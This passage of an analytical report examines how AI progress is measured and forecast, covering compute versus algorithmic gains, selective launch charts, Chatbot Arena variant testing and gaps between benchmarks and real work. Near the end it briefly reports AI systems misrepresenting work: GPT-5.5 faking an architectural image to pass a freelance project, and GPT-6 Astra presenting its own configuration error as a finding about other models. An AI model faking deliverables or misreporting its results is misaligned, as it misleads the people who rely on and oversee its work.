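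The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which by the study's formula took about 8 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-4.5 with 5,000 times as many would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times as many as Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model in the regression.

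Methods matter more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period.

### When better methods need bigger budgets

The calculations so far have assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is not true of the most important improvements. The researchers wanted to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

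Experiments compared small models trained with and without various innovations. All the changes tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

They then compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the two curves to 2023 budgets gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

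If a method's advantage grows with the budget, "methods" and "money" don't have independent shares. Suppose a new method is 5 times as efficient as the old one at a budget of 1, and 50 times at a budget of 1,000. Effective compute, in units of the old method, is then:

| | Budget of 1 | Budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 1,000 |
| New method | 5 | 50,000 |

A company that moves from the top left to the bottom right improves 50,000-fold. If it raises its budget before changing its method, the budget contributes 1,000-fold and the method 50-fold. If it changes its method first, the method contributes 5-fold and the budget 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the budget accounts for 64% of the improvement in the first case and 85% in the second, and the data don't determine which order to use.

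In the same example, measurements can show algorithmic progress without any new algorithms. If the advantage grows tenfold for every 1,000-fold increase in budget, it is proportional to the cube root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency then rises 1.7-fold a year (the cube root of 5), even if nobody invents anything after the first year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how an analyst could mistake the growing benefit of one old improvement for a series of new ones.

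The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use a later improvement called mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

According to Epoch AI, the 88% figure depends on extending curves by about five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The experiments also leave out data quality and everything after 2023, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that abilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by old methods at larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch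 AI's *AI software progress*, because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how scale dependence could limit future progress. Suppose capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. Better methods then help only until *A* reaches *T*, so if compute stops growing, capability can't exceed *T*². They also suggest, less pessimistically, that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because they expected budgets to grow. With fixed budgets, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they had. The historical data can't show how successful they would have been.

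### What if compute growth slowed?

Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies have made up some of the difference by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that runs for frontier models will reach that length around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a few more years. For now, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows spending on compute growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

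Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, the horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, and methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *T*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, log *A* grows λ/β times as fast as log *E*. If companies keep the same split of compute between experiments and training, and *F* is a power law, then the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of horizons.

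They applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The largest models in the Llama and Qwen families showed hints that extra compute was starting to produce smaller gains. If so, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

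These dates are probably too late because they are based on the old doubling time of 7 months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, which means horizons are growing nearly twice as fast. The rule can explain this only if compute also began growing nearly twice as fast, and Epoch AI's figures show no sign of that. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI could speed up research without more compute. Adding human researchers only slightly reduced the effect of halving compute growth, from a 50% cut in horizon growth to about 45%.

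The rule can still illustrate why it matters whether methods improve independently of spending. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, and growth in all compute then slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. If improvements in methods depend entirely on compute, as in the model, the doubling time rises to 6.3 months, and horizons would be about 50 times as long after three years. If methods keep improving threefold a year regardless, the doubling time rises to only 4.8 months, and horizons would be about 170 times as long. Without the slowdown, they would be about 1,000 times as long.

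### How many models have both measurements?

A forecaster needs models with known compute and known time horizons to relate the two directly. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found the public record too thin, and instead published an audit of it, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. The audit covers 62 models up to 12 August 2026, 27 of them closed and 35 with downloadable weights.

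Costa found compute estimates for all 35 open models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. The 19 without estimates included every closed model from 2026 in the sample. METR's horizons were available for 26 closed models and no open ones, so only seven models had both a compute estimate and a horizon. Costa argues that a trend line through those seven points could not show whether compute, methods, data or the way of testing caused the rise. Forecasters also cannot safely treat the missing figures as random, because companies decide what to disclose.

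The measurements also come from few sources. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results are equivalent to having only 1.85 equally represented sources.

Costa then tested whether old and new versions of a benchmark measure on the same scale, by fitting

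*g*(new score) = α + β × *g*(old score) + error

where *g* converts the scores to a chosen scale. If β is 1, the new version only shifts every score by the same amount, and growth rates stay the same. For seven models measured on both versions of METR's time horizons, β was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. That is nearly enough to explain why METR's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed its tasks, since 165/1.21 is 136.

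For six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, β was 0.98 using log-odds, 1.04 using probit (a similar S-shaped conversion), 1.31 using raw scores and 1.98 using their logarithms. Depending on the scale, an analyst could therefore conclude that scores on the two tests grow at the same pace or that scores on one grow twice as fast. This comparison and the one between METR's versions also include too few models to detect modest differences. Each has an 80% chance of detecting a β that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 31 models for METR's versions and 23 for the MMLU pair.

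Costa chose the 62 models partly because the planned forecast needed them, so the percentages describe this sample, not the whole field. METR's 73% share is especially sensitive to how the audit counts results. METR's 52 results match two horizons, at 50% and 80% reliability, for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. The regressions also treat the old scores as exact, and MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in content as well as difficulty, so comparing the two benchmarks is only a stress test.

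Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama 3.1 family on METR's tasks themselves, though less carefully than METR usually does, so the audit cannot show that open models lack time horizons altogether. Other measures of ability cover many more models with known compute, including the 809 in the MMLU-Pro study. The shortage is worst for recent closed models, whose developers have not published how much compute they used.

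## What do company charts and demonstrations show about the trend?

Developers also choose which results to publish, and they publish them mostly to promote a new model. A launch chart can mislead even if every number on it is correct, because the company picked the tests, the rival models and the testing conditions. Forecasters need to know whether those choices stay the same from one model to the next. If favourable conditions add ten points to the score of every model a company releases, its trend line is too high but has the right slope, whereas if they add ten points only to the newest model's score, progress looks faster than it was.

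### Choosing what goes on the chart

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives the new model's score on that year's AIME mathematics competition as 93.3%. xAI got this figure by having the model answer each question 64 times and counting only its most frequent answer, a method called cons@64. On a single attempt, Data Phoenix reports, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and the smaller Grok 3 mini 82%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% at its high setting. OpenAI's model was therefore ahead of both of xAI's when each had one attempt, but behind both when only xAI's models got 64.

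A vote among 64 answers helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over a dozen different answers, the right answer will almost always win. But if it is right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 50% of the time, the mistake will usually win. Voting can therefore change the ranking of models as well as raise their scores. Grok 3 mini was almost 5 points ahead of Grok 3 on single attempts, but 2.5 points behind it when each model's answers were put to a vote.

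xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had drawn its charts the same way. Data Phoenix doubts this, because OpenAI had given the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with one. That comparison put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage.

xAI could have shown a lead without any voting by choosing other tests. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini on the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A chart of those three tests would put xAI ahead, and a chart of AIME 2025 would put OpenAI ahead.

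The choice of rivals matters just as much. In a table on xAI's page, Grok 3 with reasoning turned off leads on AIME 2024 with 52.2%. xAI states that the table includes only non-reasoning models. Elsewhere on the page, it reports that Grok 3 mini scored 95.8% on the same exam with reasoning turned on.

Not every launch table favours the company that made it. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, an anonymous blog post, describes an August 2026 table in which xAI marked a competitor as the best on seven of ten benchmarks. xAI had used the best published score for each rival.

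Scores on a company's launch page can also change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. It also pointed out that ARC Prize had independently measured 99.9%, though with an especially powerful set-up. Astra scored at most 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up.

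Company charts sometimes contain errors. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a chart of how often models deceived users about coding tasks. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that the labels were 50% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was much taller. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which would fit the short bar, so the mistake was probably in the label and made GPT-5 look worse than it was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that people had been working late and were very tired, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*.

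A bar chart can exaggerate a difference if its axis doesn't start at zero, even if every label is right. xAI's page lists MMLU-Pro scores of 79.9% for Grok 3 and 72.6% for GPT-4o. Grok 3's bar would be 10% taller than GPT-4o's on a chart that starts at zero, but almost four times as tall on one that starts at 70%.

The start date of a trend chart has a similar effect. METR's doubling times from January 2026 amount to yearly growth factors of 3.6 if the trend starts in 2019, 6.9 if it starts in 2023 and 17 if it starts in 2024. METR published all three, but a company that wanted a dramatic chart could show only the last.

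### Undisclosed budgets

In December 2024, Mark Chen of OpenAI said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", when every available model scored below 2%. Chen's phrase does not specify the amount of compute. The following April, Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10%. BusinessGhana notes that the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

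Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's result and its own. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more compute, or different problems, since its set had 180 and Epoch AI's had 290. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that the model had also changed. OpenAI's staff said that they had tuned the released version for practical use and speed. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. OpenAI also reported 32% for o3-mini. Epoch AI got a different result and commented, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*).

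On a chart of FrontierMath records, o3 is a jump of at least 23 points using OpenAI's figure and about 8 using Epoch AI's. The choice of figure matters less for dating a milestone. Epoch AI has since reported roughly 27% for o4-mini, released in April 2025, so a forecaster who relied on Chen's claim to date when models reached 25% would have been about four months early.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and admits that Epoch AI had not been clear enough about the relationship. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems. This is a good reason to prefer results on problems that no developer has seen, though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the ones it has.

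Even when a company describes its set-up, the trend depends on which version of the model is plotted. Scientific American reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam by itself, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with several agents working together. The single-agent version cost $30 a month and the multi-agent version $300. The best score in early 2025 was 13.4%, so the gain was 12 points for Grok 4 by itself or 31 with several agents. In the Grok 3 dispute, neither company's charts showed what it had cost to get each model's best score, according to an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on the blog Kowatek.

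### The best of twenty

Suppose a company trains twenty variants of a model, each with a 50% chance of getting any question right. It tests them all on the same 100 questions and publishes the highest score. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score would be about 59% on average.

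| Variants tested | Expected best score, 100 questions | Expected best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 52% |
| 20 | 59% | 53% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |

If the company retested the winning variant on new questions, its expected score would be 50% again. If last year's model was just as good but the company had tested only one variant of it, the chart would show nine points of progress that had not occurred. If the company had also picked last year's model as the best of twenty variants, the two errors would cancel on average.

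These figures exaggerate the effect because they treat every answer as an independent coin toss. METR's repeated runs show that real models get many questions right every time or wrong every time, so equally good variants would normally have closer scores than this.

The largest public dispute about picking winners concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operators, LMArena, then calculate scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

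chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*_B − *S*_A)/400))

where *S* is a model's score. A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the votes between the two, and one that is 17 points ahead should win 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these contests between 243 models and found that developers could test variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. The paper's later conference version adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the high-scoring Llama 4 model was not the one Meta released.

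Singh and colleagues tried to measure the advantage. Their simulation gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage of the paper and about 100 points for 10 variants in another, which cannot both be right for the same simulation. They also entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which made these models and competes on the leaderboard.)

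In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary and that the copies' confidence intervals overlap. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this fades to zero as new votes come in. It also says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

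LMArena's operators have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. The identical copies had confidence intervals of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points too high, enough to win 53% of votes against an equally good model. With 3,000 votes per variant, the error would be smaller, so LMArena's estimate of 11 points is plausible.

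New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from finding a variant voters actually prefer. LMArena called finding such a variant a positive thing in a statement on X quoted by The Decoder. This helps people who want what Arena's voters want, but it makes the score a worse guide to other abilities. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

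### What one success proves

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the communities behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

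The proof shows that a mathematician working with such a model can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which disproves any claim that this was impossible. However, it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Even if Alpöge and Claude tried no other problem of this kind, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100% (an exact 95% interval). If other attempts failed, the rate could be lower. The proof alone also doesn't show how much the search cost, and one result can't establish a trend.

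Repeated attempts can make a rare success look like a dependable skill. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of solving it at least once in 60 attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts needs about 300 to reach the same probability. When a computer can check the answers, the failed attempts cost money but do no harm. A hospital or an airline would learn very little from such a success, because it needs the right answer on the first attempt.

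A collection of successes also leaves out failed attempts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a repository of manuscripts on well-known mathematical problems. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and that an advisory group had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. To calculate a success rate, a forecaster needs to know how many problems OpenAI's models attempted as well as how many they solved.

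A month before, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, had criticised the use of famous problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted their declaration on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major open problems. It argues that a solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study and simplify for years, whereas AI companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came out in the same week that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

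Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of mathematical understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will learn to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

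Nguyen may be right about the future of mathematics, but the medallists' argument still matters for forecasts. When a person solves a famous problem, we can reasonably infer a lot about their other abilities. That inference is riskier for an AI system, which may have solved the problem in a different way. Famous problems also make poor benchmarks because newer models may have read the solution once it exists, so the problem is no longer the same test for them as it was for older models.

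### What one failure proves

Selecting examples can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 60 attempts, so a critic willing to try 60 times can nearly always find an embarrassing answer. If the next model succeeds 99% of the time, the critic needs about 300 attempts for the same chance. A screenshot of the new failure looks like the old one, even though the error rate has fallen by four fifths.

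*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* is a more careful example, written when o3-mini was new. The post argued against reading too much into high FrontierMath scores, partly because models were going in circles on competition problems for ninth-graders. It acknowledged that OpenAI's methods might have got better results on the same problems. The models' struggles usefully showed that their ability was less even than the headline score suggested, but they were poor evidence about the direction of progress. Within two years, AI was solving major open problems.

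One failure refutes the claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake, which matters where a single mistake is dangerous. A forecaster learns more from repeated failures. If a model fails all 60 independent attempts at a task, its success rate on that task is very probably below 5%. If the next model succeeds in 20 of 60 attempts, the change is evidence of a trend.

### What a report has to disclose

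For a trend, the most useful thing a company can publish is its previous model's result under the new conditions. If both models had the same questions, tools, budget and number of attempts, the difference between them means something even if the conditions were generous. Without that comparison, outsiders have to reconstruct the conditions, and they need to know:

- the exact version of the model, and whether anyone outside the company can use it
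- which questions the company used, and whether its staff or models had seen them before
- how many variants it tested, how many attempts each had, and whether the score is an average, a vote or the best result
- the tools and the cost per task, including failed runs
- any help from people along the way
- the results it decided not to show.

Companies rarely volunteer the scores of variants they tested privately, so disclosure may require a rule. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena plans only to mark a model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes, if more than ten variants were in testing at once. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but the scores of private variants would still go unpublished.

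A demonstration also needs a list of problems fixed in advance and an account of the attempts that failed. It helps if the methods are published while they are still current. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, which had solved three hard competition problems in 2024. Mathematicians drew up the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) partly because they were frustrated with this kind of secrecy.

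A result with missing details can still go on a chart if it is compared only with results obtained in similar ways. OpenAI's 25% mathematics score for o3 belongs with internal results at high compute budgets, and Epoch AI's 10% belongs with results for released models tested in a fixed set-up. Connecting the two scores would wrongly suggest that o3 lost more than half its mathematical ability in four months.

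## Do benchmark trends match AI's performance in actual work?

AI is improving quickly on both benchmarks and actual work, but it succeeds much less often at actual work. It is harder to tell whether progress is also slower there, and the answer depends on how reliable the work has to be.

### Why benchmarks and work can diverge

A benchmark task usually comes with everything the model needs, including exact instructions and a test for the right answer. But an employee asked to find out why sales fell in March must decide which records matter, get them from colleagues, and judge when the explanation is good enough. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks that try to resemble paid digital work more closely. Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice too. However, even these tasks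 are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

Automatic checking also makes a task useful for training models, which can skew a benchmark's trend. Suppose half of a job is coding that a computer can check and the other half is judgement. If a year of training raises a model's success rate by 20 percentage points on the coding and 5 on the judgement, its success rate across the whole job rises by 12.5 points. A coding benchmark would rise by 20 points, so it would overstate the pace of progress as well as the level of performance.

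Designers also often base a benchmark's difficulty on what current models can do, as Hong, Burnham and Bye point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). A rising score then shows that new models beat old ones, but not how close they are to matching a competent employee.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete tasks its researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users.

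OpenAI had described its method two months earlier in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably include many that depend on judgement. The September rates also counted successes with human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents contribute to many more tasks than they finish alone.

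They are also expensive at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% although the agents are no better. Changes in the mix could also understate improvement, because researchers who have come to trust their agents may give them harder tasks of the same length.

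### Naam's 33-fold gap

To compare these results, and similar ones from Google, with what benchmarks would predict, Naam converts models' scores on the ECI into 80% time horizons on METR's scale. For the companies' own models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The ratios are 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress.

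In another of Naam's charts, the benchmark frontier on 1 September is a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, and concludes that the gap is widening.

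One of Naam's three objections is that the ECI may be the wrong starting measure, and this does weaken the larger ratios. METR's longest 50% horizon for a public model was 27 hours in November, and a model's 80% horizon must be shorter than its 50% horizon. So if Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, like the internal figures it goes with, it is too high. With a slope of 0.7 per doubling, METR's 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours. That is about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the smaller ratio still holds without the ECI.

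Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. This could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133 when the comparison switches to the frontier. But it cannot explain the ratio of 33, because that compares OpenAI's models with their own benchmark scores.

According to Anthropic's own figures, which The Rundown AI reports, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude, so nobody can convert this share into a success rate. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of it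 had several plausible interpretations.

The remaining objection is that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. A benchmark designer can remove a task that nobody can do, but a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke. How much these impossible tasks matter depends on the shape of the success curve.

### Is the level different, or the growth?

OpenAI's four success rates are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, they are one doubling apart. In March the log-odds of success were −1.21 for the shorter tasks and −1.90 for the longer ones, a fall of 0.69 per doubling. Following that line back to log-odds of zero gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. The same steps give the other horizons:

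| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% reliability, METR's time horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, but the doubling times are fairly close, at 3.6 and 5 months. At 80% reliability, growth differs too, because the internal horizon has barely grown.

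The 80% result is much less secure. The October figure is more than three doublings below the length of the shorter group of tasks, so it depends heavily on the slope, which comes from only two success rates. If agents had completed 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would be under 5 months instead of 19. Kwa's warning about METR's own 80% horizons applies here too. In log-odds, success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon.

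Impossible tasks would have a similar effect. If 15% of the tasks in both months were impossible, the October 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 34 minutes, with a doubling time of about 7 months. This would only halve the 33-fold gap, but it would remove most of the apparent slowness. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%.

Naam's claim about the level is therefore well supported, but the claim about growth is much weaker. ErnestScribbler found that the growth rate was steadier than the level in METR's data, but OpenAI's data don't show that stability at 80%, and Naam's growth estimate covers only four months.

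### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work outside AI research, using 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's.

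When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which would be 38 of the 240 projects. In July 2026, 新智元 reported 16.1% for Fable 5. This figure differs because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

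The best success rate rose sixfold in under a year, but AI still fails at more than four fifths of the projects. Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

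The same study shows that AI judges can exaggerate progress. The researchers adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with people on the overall success rate of older models, about 3%. It then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had faked one architectural picture with an image generator, which a judge could detect only by opening and inspecting the 3D model. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but its scores would have roughly tripled the apparent progress. If OpenAI's classifier also overestimates the success of newer agents, part of the rise from 23% to 46% isn't real, although OpenAI tried to include only tasks with a known outcome.

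The Center for AI Safety does not report a time horizon for these projects because the time a project takes a person did not predict how hard it was for AI. Current models can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish some that take a person hours, such as digital art, in minutes. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) also found a pattern unlike METR's. Workers made more than 17,000 evaluations of AI on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations, and the results showed gradual improvement across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden surges in a few.

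When task length has little effect on a model's success rate, a small change in that rate can greatly change its time horizon. Suppose a model's success on tasks of a certain length rises from 45% to 55%. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.7 with each doubling of length, its 50% horizon grows by about half, but if they fall by only 0.2, the horizon quadruples. The plain success rate is a better measure for varied work in which length matters little.

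### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best of the six models tested. Each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee, but Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected.

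For example, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed that finding.

Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly equal on the ECI. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which limits how far a company can rely on a model to check itself.

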